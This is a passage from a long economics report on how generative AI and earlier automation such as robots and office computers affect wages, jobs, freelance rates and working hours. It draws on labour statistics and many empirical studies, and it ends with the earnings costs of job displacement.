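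Technology and bargaining power can also reinforce each other. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, argue that technology and globalisation reduced workers' share of income mainly by making job loss more costly, which weakened workers' bargaining power. In Leduc and Liu's model, giving workers a smaller share of the gain had much weaker effects when firms did not have the option to automate. Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought* describes a review by David Autor that also treats technology as one of several forces, alongside weaker unions and lower minimum wages.

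Labor institutions such as the minimum wage and unions cannot easily explain the recent gap in white-collar pay on their own. The minimum wage rarely affects what accountants earn, and unions had been in decline for decades before 2022, so neither explains why starting pay for jobs exposed to AI would fall behind starting pay for other jobs in the same firm after ChatGPT's release. But weak institutions may explain why workers had little protection once demand for their work fell. An accountant who negotiates alone depends more on rival offers than one whose salary follows a collective pay scale.

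Some unions have negotiated limits on how employers use AI, but there is little evidence yet on whether these limits protect pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026) shows that wages and salaries rose 4.3% for private-sector union workers in the year to September 2026, compared with 3.0% for other workers. With inflation at about 3.7%, real wages rose roughly 0.6% for union workers and fell roughly 0.7% for others. These figures do not separate contracts that mention AI from those that don't, and union members often work in different jobs from other workers.

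### The labour share and real pay in 2026

Workers received 53.0% of output in the US nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is now the lowest share on record, because the bureau has revised up the 52.8% it first reported for the second quarter.

Real pay has also fallen on most measures. Private-sector wages and salaries fell 0.6% after inflation in the year to September 2026, according to the Employment Cost Index, which holds the mix of jobs constant. Average hourly earnings fell 0.7% after inflation over the same period, but weekly earnings fell only 0.1% because people worked slightly longer weeks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Earnings* (2026).

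By contrast, real hourly compensation rose 1.0% in the year to the third quarter, according to the bureau's productivity data. That measure includes benefits, which have risen faster than wages. But benefits explain only part of the difference, because total compensation in the Employment Cost Index rose 3.4%, still less than prices.

None of these figures can be attributed to AI. Most of the fall in the labour share came before generative AI, with the share dropping from 63% in 2000 to about 56% by 2019 (Bloomberg News, *Robots Are Hurting U.S. Workers Wages, Regional Fed Study Finds*). Leduc and Liu (2019), in *Are Workers Losing to Robots?*, attribute a substantial part of that decline to earlier automation and the threat of it. Output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its average since 1947, so it shows no sudden jump that would suggest AI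 caused the latest fall.

Real pay has fallen partly because prices have risen faster. Indeed's Hiring Lab links some of the higher inflation in the second quarter to energy prices and the conflict in Iran. Berger (2026), in *Employer Cost Index Recap (Q3/September)*, reports that employers' health insurance contributions rose 6.4% over the year, which may have left less money for raises. 凤凰网 also notes that pay growth was unusually fast during the pandemic labour shortage and has since returned towards its earlier rate.

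If AI were the main reason for the fall in real pay, white-collar workers would probably have done worse than others. The evidence from the Employment Cost Index is mixed. Its quarterly figures imply that total compensation rose about 3.6% over the year for managers and professionals, slightly more than the private-sector average. It rose only about 2.7% for sales and office staff, many of whom do work that AI can do, but growth within that group was weakest for sales workers, at about 2.2%.

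## Freelance rates, working hours and workload

Freelancers have no salary contract, so AI can change both their rates and how much work they get within weeks. Salaried employees face a slower risk that their workload will grow until they earn less per hour, even though their salary seldom falls. Annual salary figures don't measure changes in freelance work or this drop in employees' hourly pay.

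### Fewer contracts or lower rates

Much of the evidence on freelancers comes from Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire people for short, mostly remote projects. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) covers about 80,000 of its freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, writers, editors and proofreaders took on 2% fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less affected occupations, and earned 5.2% less. Designers and artists saw similar declines, of 2.1% in jobs and 5.2% in earnings, after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out earlier in 2022.

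It is tempting to subtract 2 from 5.2 and conclude that pay per job fell by about 3%. That doesn't work, because most freelancers start no job in a given month. The researchers used a formula that can handle those zeros, but with so many of them its results are not ordinary percentages. Their other estimates separate volume from price better. The share of writers who started at least one job in a month fell by about 10%. Those who did find work took 4.7% fewer jobs and earned 5.1% less. Roughly, then:

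number of jobs = 0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86, or 14% fewer

total earnings = 0.90 × 0.949 = 0.85, or 15% lower

pay per job = 0.949 / 0.953 = 0.996, or 0.4% lower

By this calculation, the losses were larger than the headline figures, and nearly all of them came from fewer contracts. But the income estimate is imprecise enough that pay per job could still have fallen by several percent. Pay per job also differs from an hourly rate, because a client can ask for more work at the same price, and Upwork's public data rarely include hours.

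More skilled freelancers, whether judged by ratings, past income or rates, lost at least as much work as others, and some estimates suggest they lost more. They charged more per job and did not cut their prices much once AI tools arrived, which may have made the tools seem like better value.

The study ended five months after ChatGPT's release and missed anyone who had already closed their account. Demand soon fell further. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) cites research by Demirci and colleagues, who found that posts for easily automated writing and coding work fell 21% within eight months relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell 17%. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Teutloff and colleagues found the sharpest falls in short-term jobs.

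### Freelance work in 2025 and 2026

Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) separate hourly pay from the amount of work more directly in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, and find that AI-related projects are bigger but pay about the same per hour. They work at OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in showing that AI creates work. They compared posts for jobs involving AI, such as building a chatbot or improving AI output, with other posts in the same category and month. Clients offered only 1.5% more per hour for the AI-related work, but the freelancers they hired by the hour worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Budgets for fixed-price projects were 52% higher.

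This comparison cannot show whether AI has lowered rates across the platform, because it compares different kinds of post at the same time. Changes in the number of posts are more informative. Between early 2023 and early 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall, while video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace. Of 63 categories, 43 fit the pattern expected if clients were using ChatGPT in place of freelancers, with categories prominent in ChatGPT use losing share on Upwork and the others gaining it.

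Clients' spending has also fallen. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. The share of firms' spending that went to online freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had used the marketplaces in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. Among the firms that had relied on freelancers most, AI spending rose by only three cents for each dollar cut from marketplace spending.

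The three cents do not include the time of employees who now do the work with AI, so the saving is smaller than it looks. The sample includes only firms that paid freelancers in both of the first two quarters of 2022, so it leaves out firms that started later. Some of the firms in it would have finished their projects and stopped by 2025 anyway. Stevens also notes that spending at the most reliant firms may have been falling before ChatGPT was released. Spending is price times quantity, so it is impossible to tell from the records whether firms paid lower rates or bought less work.

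Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025, 21 of whom used generative AI. One said that clients still wanted to hire her but offered less, saying they could do the job with AI. Another said that designers had an informal rule against charging less than five dollars for a logo, but prices had since fallen to between one and three dollars. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then design templates and AI. Only three of the 30 directly described pressure on prices, so the interviews show how AI can lower prices but not how often it does.

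Hasan calls the freelancers' position an "adoption bind" because each one uses AI to keep up, but prices fall when competitors and clients have the same tools. Suppose a writer sells eight articles a month at $200 each and spends five hours on each, earning $1,600 for 40 hours of work, or $40 an hour. If AI cuts the time to two hours per article and the price drops to $100, the writer makes $50 an hour but only $800 a month from eight articles. To earn $1,600 again, the writer has to sell 16 articles a month while clients are commissioning fewer. Experiments that measure how much faster people write with AI would capture the time saved but not the lost income.

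### Translators

Translators have competed with software for longer than most white-collar workers. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate launched as an app in 2010. Translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more, and demand for foreign-language skills fell in other occupations too. Frey puts the shortfall at about 28,000 translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. Most of these were jobs that employers never created, since the profession was still growing for much of that time. In June 2024, Michigan Public reported that the predicted mass loss of translators' jobs had still not happened.

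Translators' pay has also fallen relative to the average US worker's since peaking around 2010, about when the number of translators nearly stopped growing, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. With newer AI tools, their numbers have begun to fall, and their share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak. If machine translation had only made the job easier to enter, Autor and Thompson's theory would predict lower pay but more translators. Since both pay and employment fell behind, lower demand is more likely to be the main cause. Freelance translators also completed fewer tasks and earned less on average after ChatGPT's release, according to research reviewed in *AI and jobs*.

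Many agencies now ask translators to correct machine-translated drafts (post-editing) and offer less per word for it. The effect on hourly earnings depends on the quality of the draft. A translator who charges 10 cents a word and translates 500 words an hour makes $50 an hour. At 5 cents a word, the same translator makes $45 an hour if the draft is good enough to correct 900 words in that time, but only $30 if it is poor and they can correct only 600. Halving the rate can therefore reduce hourly earnings by 10% or 40%, and the translator may not know which until the work is done.

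*From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers in general face this shift from making things to checking them, and that the shift reinforces itself. As the market values their skills less, they rely on AI to get by and stop learning in depth, which reduces the value of their skills further. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure it.

### What carries over to salaried staff

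Ramp's *AI's first substitution* gives two reasons why AI affects freelancers first. A client can stop hiring them without severance pay or a formal process, and they usually sell separate tasks, such as a logo or a blog post, that need little knowledge of the company. By contrast, a firm that replaces its communications officer with ChatGPT loses someone who knows the customers and can deal with complaints. Hui and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that the effects they estimate would be as large in ordinary employment.

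Part of their result does bear on salaried work. Freelance prices can fall freely, yet most of the early loss seems to have come from a drop in the number of contracts. Employers' reluctance to cut salaries is therefore unlikely to be the only reason AI would affect jobs more than pay. Freelancers may also have switched to other kinds of project instead of accepting lower prices. Yiu and colleagues, whom Chin and colleagues cite, found that freelancers more exposed to AI did move away from their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts. An employee with years of training in one profession would find such a move harder, so more of the loss should fall on pay.

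### When the salary stays the same and the week gets longer

Many salaried professionals and managers get no extra pay for overtime. If AI leads their employer to expect more from them, they can work longer while their salary stays where it was. For someone who earns $80,000 a year:

40 hours a week: $80,000 / (52 × 40) = $38.46 an hour

43 hours a week: $80,000 / (52 × 43) = $35.78 an hour

Hourly pay has fallen by 7%, and restoring it would take a raise to $86,000. Payroll records of base pay, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, would show no change. The longer week can also leave fewer jobs for other people. If 100 employees each work three more hours a week, the employer gains 300 hours, as much as 7.5 new full-time employees would provide.

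The main evidence that this may be happening comes from *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute intervals. Such diaries are better than asking people how long they usually work, because many simply answer 40 hours. The sample covers about 124,000 people from 2004 to 2023 and excludes the technology sector.

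Jiang and colleagues found that from 2022 to 2023, working time rose by 3.75 hours a week more in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure to generative AI than in one at the 25th, and leisure fell by about as much. The increase appeared only in occupations where people normally worked less than 45 hours a week. Over the whole period, using a broader measure of AI, they found a difference of 2.25 hours between occupations at those two percentiles, which shrank to 1.15 hours once they removed permanent differences between occupations.

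An increase of 3.75 hours in the first year after ChatGPT's release is surprisingly large, given how few firms had reorganised work around it. Each person describes a single day, which the researchers multiply by seven to get weekly hours, and the sample includes days off and some unemployed people. Average hours can therefore rise because more people were at work on the day surveyed, even if nobody's working day got longer. The longer-run result held when the researchers left out people who were unemployed or absent from work. But it depends on a measure that matches job descriptions to AI patents, and those patents include touch-screen gestures and video doorbells, so the result may reflect digital technology in general as much as AI.

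### Monitoring and competition

Jiang and colleagues offer three explanations for longer hours. AI may make each hour of work more productive, so employers want more hours and workers gain more from working them. It may also help employers monitor staff. Finally, competition may stop workers from taking the productivity gains as free time.

One study tested the effect of monitoring in 65 occupations that people could do from home when the pandemic began in 2020. Many employers adopted software at that time to track and rate remote staff. Working time then rose by 2.2 hours a week more in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure to such software than in those at the 25th. Self-employed people, who have no employer to watch them, showed no such pattern. This is fairly good evidence that monitoring lengthened working hours, although it concerns the pandemic years and not generative AI.

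Workers' bargaining power also affected how much hours rose. Where AI complements people's work, hours rose less in places with many competing employers. Where firms struggled most to keep staff, the increase was 2.9 hours smaller, a difference about as large as the whole average effect. On one of two measures, hours also rose more in industries where firms compete hard for customers. In those industries, customers receive much of the gain from AI through lower prices or better service, leaving employers little to share with staff. If AI has weakened white-collar workers' outside options since 2022, as Azar and colleagues suggest, that could also harm them by lengthening their hours.

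The researchers doubt that staff were covering for dismissed colleagues, because exposure had no clear relation to employment over the period. Some of the extra time may also be voluntary. Gans points out in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* that people spend unpaid time, which payroll data do not record, on tasks they enjoy. But employees in more exposed jobs rated their work-life balance slightly lower on the review site Glassdoor, so more enjoyable work probably does not explain all of the extra time.

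Longer hours do not prove that hourly pay fell. Jiang and colleagues found that hourly wages were higher where AI complemented people's work, even after they allowed for permanent differences between occupations. For salaried staff, however, they calculated hourly wages by dividing weekly pay by the hours people said they usually work. Someone who still reports 40 hours but now works 43 would appear to earn $38.46 an hour, as before, so this method would miss the fall in their actual hourly pay. Neither this study nor the payroll records can rule out such a fall.

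### Workers who save time

Other evidence suggests that AI has made work easier for some people. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for the Bank of Korea. They asked how AI had changed the time particular tasks took and how much each person produced. Those who had used AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%. About half of the users saved almost no time.

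Suh and Oh found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time workers said they saved with AI and the change in output they reported. If workers had used the saved time to produce more, those who saved the most should have reported the largest increases, so Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gain as leisure at work. The correlation may also be low because people cannot judge their time savings or output well, since random errors in both answers would push it towards zero. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, which Suh and Oh attribute partly to inexperience with the tools.

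*The Household Impact of Generative AI* similarly found, using US browsing records from 2021 to 2024, that people who adopted generative AI at home spent more time on leisure sites and no less on productive tasks. This is weak evidence about paid hours, but it shows that people do not always fill saved time with more work.

The next table applies the estimates to a fixed salary of $80,000 and a starting week of 40 hours.

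| Source of the estimate | Weekly hours | Pay per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and Oh, AI users | 38.5 | $39.98 | +4.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues, within occupations | 41.15 | $37.39 | −2.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2022 to 2023 | 43.75 | $35.16 | −8.6% |

The studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. The Korean workers compared the time their tasks took with their own estimates of the time needed without AI. The American diaries cover the whole working day, including any new tasks that fill the time AI saves. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on recorded hours in Denmark, but official records of contracted or paid hours can miss slack time during the workday and unpaid overtime.

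Leisure at work may not last once managers notice it. If 100 employees each save 3.8% of their time, the total is almost the working time of four people. The employer can reclaim that time by leaving the next four vacancies unfilled and sharing out the work, which would leave the remaining staff as busy as before on the same salary.

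## What robots and office computers did to wages and employment

Generative AI has been in wide use for about four years, too short a time to show whether it will ultimately harm workers more through lower pay or lost jobs. Economists have studied earlier waves of automation for decades. When US factories installed robots, lost jobs made up slightly more than half of the local damage at first, but lower pay accounted for most of it in a later estimate. Office computers eliminated many middle-paid jobs. Over several decades, automation's clearest effect on US workers has been on their relative pay.

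### Robots in US local economies

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 commuting zones, the areas within which people live and work, between 1990 and 2007. Robot makers report sales by industry and country but not by town, so the researchers estimated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries. In simplified form:

exposure = sum over industries of (share of local employment × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

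If 10% of a zone's workers are in an industry that adds 50 robots per thousand workers, and the zone's other industries add none, the zone's exposure is 5 robots per thousand workers. The researchers used robot growth in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting robots, so that a slump in one American industry would not distort the measure. They also compared the pay of workers of the same age, sex, education and race, so that changes in the mix of people employed would have less effect on the results.

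One more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points, or about 1%, and hourly pay by 0.77%, relative to other zones. The employment loss was about six jobs per robot. The national effects are smaller because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and higher profits. Nationally, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and pay by 0.42%. These national estimates depend on a model of how zones trade with one another. MIT Sloan put the total loss at about 400,000 jobs.

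The next table converts the employment effects to percentages, so that the two losses can be compared.

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Employment | Hourly pay | Employment's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, 1990–2007 | −1.0% | −0.8% | about 55% |
| Local, 1990–2014 | −0.6% | −1.1% | about 35% |
| National, 1990–2007 | −0.5% | −0.4% | about 55% |

Extending the period by seven years reverses the order. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that pay kept adjusting and that employers then restored some of the lost jobs. One would expect this if employers are slow to lower pay. But the longer period includes the 2008–09 recession, and the margins of error are wide enough that the change in the employment estimate could be due to chance.

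About three quarters of the extra people without work left the labour force. Only a quarter counted as unemployed, so most of the lost employment would not have shown up in the unemployment rate. Claims for retirement and disability benefits also rose.

Employment also fell outside the factories, in construction, retail and personal services, probably because local people had less to spend. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no occupation in which local employment clearly grew to offset the losses. Pay fell up to the 85th percentile among workers without a college degree, but among graduates it fell significantly only for about the lowest-paid 15%.

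The car industry used 38% of all robots and explains two thirds of the difference in exposure between zones, so the study's results could reflect that industry's troubles rather than the effect of robots. But robots in other industries had similar estimated effects, although those estimates are less precise, especially for pay. The most exposed zones had also not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990.

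### Young workers in Germany

Germany installed far more robots per worker than the United States, yet its total employment did not fall. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar method to social security records from 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014. The table shows the estimated effect of one more robot per thousand workers.

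| | Employment | Average pay | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −0.47% | −0.11% | −0.52% |
| Other sectors | +0.72% | +0.09% | +0.57% |
| All sectors | +0.07% | −0.04% | +0.06% |

In manufacturing, about four fifths of the loss came from lost jobs. The average county added 4.6 robots per thousand workers, which implies that its manufacturing employment fell by about 2% over 20 years. Other sectors added roughly as many jobs as manufacturing lost, mainly at firms that sell services such as IT, cleaning and security to other businesses.

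These estimates are less certain than the paper's summary suggests. Counties with similar industries tend to have similar outcomes, and once Dauth and colleagues account for this, none of the figures in the table is statistically significant. The data can rule out large losses in total employment, but they are weaker evidence that service jobs fully replaced the lost factory jobs.

Employees in areas exposed to robots became more likely to stay at their original plant, usually in a different and better-paid occupation. But workers who left found it harder to get another manufacturing job, and people who entered the labour market after 1994 were less likely to start in manufacturing. This drop in young entrants accounts for about half of the sector's lost employment. Many started in services instead, and more went to university rather than into apprenticeships.

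Dauth and colleagues also followed about 720,000 people who worked in manufacturing in 1994, comparing workers at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots with those at the 25th. Over the next 20 years, the more exposed workers earned about €3,400 less in total, or 8.7% of one year's pay, but the difference is not statistically significant. Among machine operators, the gap was about 41% of one year's pay, or roughly 2% of pay each year. More exposed managers, engineers and scientists did not earn less and may have earned more.

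Employers hired fewer young people while existing staff kept their jobs, which closely resembles the pattern for AI in the ADP payroll data. In Germany, though, a study of manufacturing alone would have counted only the openings that disappeared. Whether young people lost out depended on what they earned in services, which the regional estimates do not establish.

Strong unions seem to have helped existing staff without shutting out young workers. Where union membership was above average, robots increased retention at workers' original plants about twice as much as elsewhere, and the shortfall in young entrants was a third as large. Meng and Chen found the opposite for young Americans in industries exposed to AI, whose employment fell more in unionised settings. Both comparisons are imprecise, and neither shows that unions caused the difference.

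### Newer estimates

The US losses may not be a general rule. Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, studied the same 722 US zones over five-year intervals between 2005 and 2016. Robots reduced employment and pay in the earlier intervals but raised both in the later ones, mainly because of changes in the car industry.

This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that the loss of pay was larger by 2014. Both findings could be right if early losses lasted while newer robots did no further harm. Car makers' recovery after the 2008–09 recession could also have made the later robots look more beneficial than they were.

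Two reviews pooled results from many countries. *Robots vs. workers. Evidence from a meta-analysis* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) combined 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment and 195 of their effect on wages, and found that both effects were minimal on average. The effects were worse in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations. *Robots and Wages* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2025) collected 2,468 wage estimates from 55 papers and also found an average close to zero. It found signs that researchers who study the United States prefer to report negative results, so the true American wage loss may be smaller than the published estimates.

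Robots can harm some workers even when their average effect is near zero. In the German data, gains in services offset losses in factories.

Firms that adopt robots often grow. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, found that employment at US plants that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 rose about 15% relative to similar plants that did not. But employment fell at the other plants, partly because the adopters took business from them. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites the same pattern in France and Spain. If an adopter grows from 100 workers to 105 while its rival shrinks from 100 to 91, the adopter has about 15% more workers than its rival, although the two together have lost four jobs. Studies that compare firms with and without AI can likewise show a relative gain for adopters even when total employment falls.

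### Office computers and middle-paid jobs

Computers are a closer precedent than robots for white-collar workers, but regional comparisons are less informative about their effects. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that US zones whose industries invested more in information technology had no fall in employment and slightly faster pay growth. In the German data, counties with more such investment had slower employment growth. Neither study was designed to measure the effect of computers, and in a regional total, gains for analysts can offset losses for clerks in the same office.

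In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane matched official descriptions of occupations to US employment data from 1960 to 1998. Where computers spread, people did less routine work, both manual and clerical, and more work that required solving problems or dealing with other people. They estimated that this shift explains about 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations, which a count of job titles would not show.

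Routine jobs were mostly in the middle of the pay range. Autor calculated in *The Polarization of Job Opportunities in the U.S. Labor Market* (2010) that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 57% of US employment in 1979 to 46% in 2009. Employment grew faster in high-paid professional and managerial work and in low-paid services such as care, cleaning and food preparation. Economists call this job polarisation. Terzidis, Brakman and colleagues pooled 56 studies of technology and trade in *Unpacking the Nexus* (2025) and found a compatible pattern, in which technology raised the employment of both low-skilled and high-skilled workers.

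Factory jobs also moved abroad, so computers were not the only cause. A falling share of employment does not always mean fewer jobs. If an economy grows from 100 million jobs to 130 million and office work stays at 18 million, office work's share drops from 18% to about 14%.

In *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* (2016), Guido Matias Cortes tracked routine workers using a survey that has followed American families since 1968. The more able tended to move up into professional and managerial jobs, where their pay grew faster than that of workers who stayed in routine jobs. The less able tended to move down into manual service jobs and earned less than those who stayed, at least at first. Those who stayed had slower pay growth than people who stayed in any other kind of work.

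Cortes followed the same people over time, so the departure of the most able workers cannot explain that slow growth. His routine group combines office and factory workers, though, and some jobs in it could do better, as accounting clerks did when software left them with the harder work. Even so, his result shows that a worker could keep a job throughout the computer era and still fall behind in pay.

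Other people stopped working or never entered these occupations. In *Disappearing Routine Jobs* (2017), Cortes, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu traced most of the decline in routine jobs to a few groups, which for office work included women with a moderate level of education. The same groups accounted for much of the rise in low-paid service work and in the number of people without a job. In the researchers' model of the labour market, automation explained only a small part of these changes. Routine work declined as computers spread, but researchers still dispute how much of the decline computers caused.

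### Why the long-run effect appears in relative pay

The strongest claim for the pay channel comes from another paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born abroad, and measured how many of each group's tasks automation had taken over since 1980. Somewhat simplified, the measure is:

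task displacement = sum over industries of (share of the group's pay earned there × how concentrated the group is in routine jobs there × fall in the industry's labour share linked to automation)

Suppose a group of workers earns half its pay in an industry where automation has cut the labour share by 20%. Within that industry, the group is 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as the average worker. If the group's other industries have not automated, its task displacement is 0.5 × 1.5 × 20% = 15%.

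Groups of workers that lost more tasks to automation had much slower pay growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that relative pay declines among these groups account for 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016. In later work on jobs that pay a premium, they estimated automation's contribution at 52%.

The effect appears in pay because of how the groups are defined. A typist who takes a job in a shop leaves her occupation but stays in her group, where she is still counted as employed, at lower pay. She also competes for shop work with people like her who never worked in an office, which holds down their pay. Over 36 years, most people who lose routine work find other work or retire, and younger members of the group start in whatever jobs are left.

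The 50% to 70% figure is the share of changes in relative pay that automation explains. It doesn't measure how much of automation's harm came through pay, so automation could still have harmed workers more through lost employment. The basic model also assumes a fixed number of workers in each group, which is equivalent to setting the elasticity of supply to zero in the supply-and-demand formula. This assumption makes the whole loss fall on pay.

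Critics can also question the measure of automation, because an industry's labour share may fall when a few firms gain market power, employers outsource work or unions weaken. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for market power and the decline of unions, and still found a relation between task displacement and pay. Other reasons why employers came to want fewer people without degrees are harder to rule out, since those people also lost the most tasks.

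The study compares groups with one another, so it omits any productivity gain that raised everyone's pay. It also does not explain why pay diverged among people with the same education, age and background.

### How AI differs from robots

AI has spread much faster than robots did. US employers took 14 years, from 1993 to 2007, to add one robot per thousand workers. Robots are slow to install partly because about two thirds of their cost goes to specialists who set up, program and maintain them. Chatbots need no such work. Two years after ChatGPT's release, 43% of employers in the Danish survey were encouraging staff to use them.

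If AI spreads quickly, more of the loss should at first come through jobs rather than pay. Suppose pay in an occupation has to fall by 6.7% relative to other jobs, as in the earlier example of workers with few alternatives. Over 14 years, employers can do this by making raises about half a percentage point smaller each year. Over three years, they would have to make raises about 2.3 points smaller each year, which is harder without outright pay cuts unless inflation is high. Employers who can't lower pay that fast will hire fewer people. AI agents that need access to a firm's data and a redesign of its work may spread more slowly than chatbots, which would give pay more time to adjust.

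Robots were also concentrated in a few places. Exposure to robots was higher in Detroit than in West Palm Beach, Florida, by about nine robots per thousand workers. When a car plant cut jobs, nearby shops and builders lost customers too. Migration out of these areas was only about a quarter as large as the fall in employment.

Office work is spread across nearly every city, so AI is less likely to ruin any one local economy. But an accountant who moves from Chicago to Dallas will find the same software there. For workers who cannot escape by moving, more of the loss should come through lower pay. Because AI's effect is spread across regions, comparisons between regions will also miss more of it than they did for robots.

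Two regional studies of earlier kinds of AI found lost employment. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2025), compared US commuting zones between 2000 and 2020, measuring exposure to AI by the growth in AI-related professions. Employment fell in more exposed zones, and services accounted for more of the decline than manufacturing. Huang (2024), in an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that the employment rate declined more between 2010 and 2021 in zones that adopted more AI.

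In both studies, most of the people who lost work were not highly educated. Losses in the first study were greatest among low-skilled and production workers, while employment rose among the best-paid workers and those in science and technology. Huang found that most of the decline was among middle-skilled workers. Both studies end before ChatGPT was released, and generative AI can do much more of what highly paid people do.

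Most Americans who lost work to robots had no degree, and many left the labour force, some of them for disability benefits. Graduates who lose work to AI may be more likely to keep working for less, because even a worse job usually pays them far more than any benefit. The loss would then appear in national statistics more as lower pay than as lower employment. But graduates can often afford to search longer for a job in their field, which would keep more of them out of work for a time.

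The biggest difference between AI and earlier automation may be which other jobs people can move into. German school-leavers who missed out on factory work found jobs in business services, and the more able American clerks became professionals and managers. AI can now do part of the work in many of those jobs. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites research finding that machine learning affects different occupations from earlier automation and can do at least some tasks in most jobs.

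Nursing, teaching and skilled trades are less exposed to AI, but a 45-year-old analyst would need years of training to enter them, and the pay may be lower. If AI keeps displaced office workers from moving up into better-paid work and leaves them mainly these jobs or low-paid services, they will push down pay in other jobs more than clerks did in the 1990s. New professional work could reduce this effect, as it did when some clerks moved up, but only if AI does not take over the new tasks as soon as they appear.

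## How much job loss costs a worker compared with slower pay growth

Lost jobs and lower pay are partly the same harm, because people who lose a long-held job usually find another that pays less. In the United States, a man who loses a stable job when unemployment is low loses about 1.4 years of earnings over the next 20 years, mostly through lower earnings after he returns to work. A 5% pay shortfall that lasts ten years costs each worker about 0.4 years of earnings. If 1,000 workers have that shortfall, their combined loss is about the same as the loss from 276 such layoffs.

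### Lower pay after a layoff

Economists call the permanent layoff of an established worker a displacement. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, followed long-serving employees who left struggling firms in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. These workers' long-term losses averaged 25% of earnings a year. The losses varied little by age or sex, but more by industry and local labour market conditions. Earnings began to fall behind even before the workers left, so part of the loss first appeared as weaker pay in their old jobs.

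Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used nationwide U.S. Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to compare the earnings of men who lost their jobs with those of similar men who kept theirs. The men who lost their jobs were 50 or younger, had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees, and left when it permanently cut at least 30% of its staff. Those who lost their jobs while the economy was growing earned 25% less in the first year and still earned about 10% less 10 to 20 years later. In recessions, the loss was 39% in the first year and 15% to 20% in the long run.

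To add up losses from different years, Davis and von Wachter gave less weight to later ones, using an interest rate of 5% after inflation:

total loss = year 1 + year 2 / 1.05 + year 3 / 1.05² + … + year 20 / 1.05¹⁹

The total loss from a layoff was 1.4 years of previous earnings when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. For someone who earned $80,000 a year, that is $112,000 or $224,000. The table breaks this down further, and its last column compares the loss with what the person would have earned over the same period without the layoff.

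| Who lost the job, and when | Loss in years of previous earnings | Share of expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Men, unemployment below 5% | 1.1 | 9.9% |
| Men, unemployment 5.0–5.9% | 1.6 | 10.9% |
| Men, unemployment 8% or more | 2.8 | 19.8% |
| Women, all years | 1.5 | 10.9% |
| Men aged 21–30, all years | 2.1 | 9.8% |
| Men aged 41–50, all years (15-year total) | 1.8 | 15.9% |

Men in their twenties lost a smaller share of their expected earnings than men in their forties. Their losses equaled more years of their previous earnings, but mainly because they had been earning little and could expect large raises.

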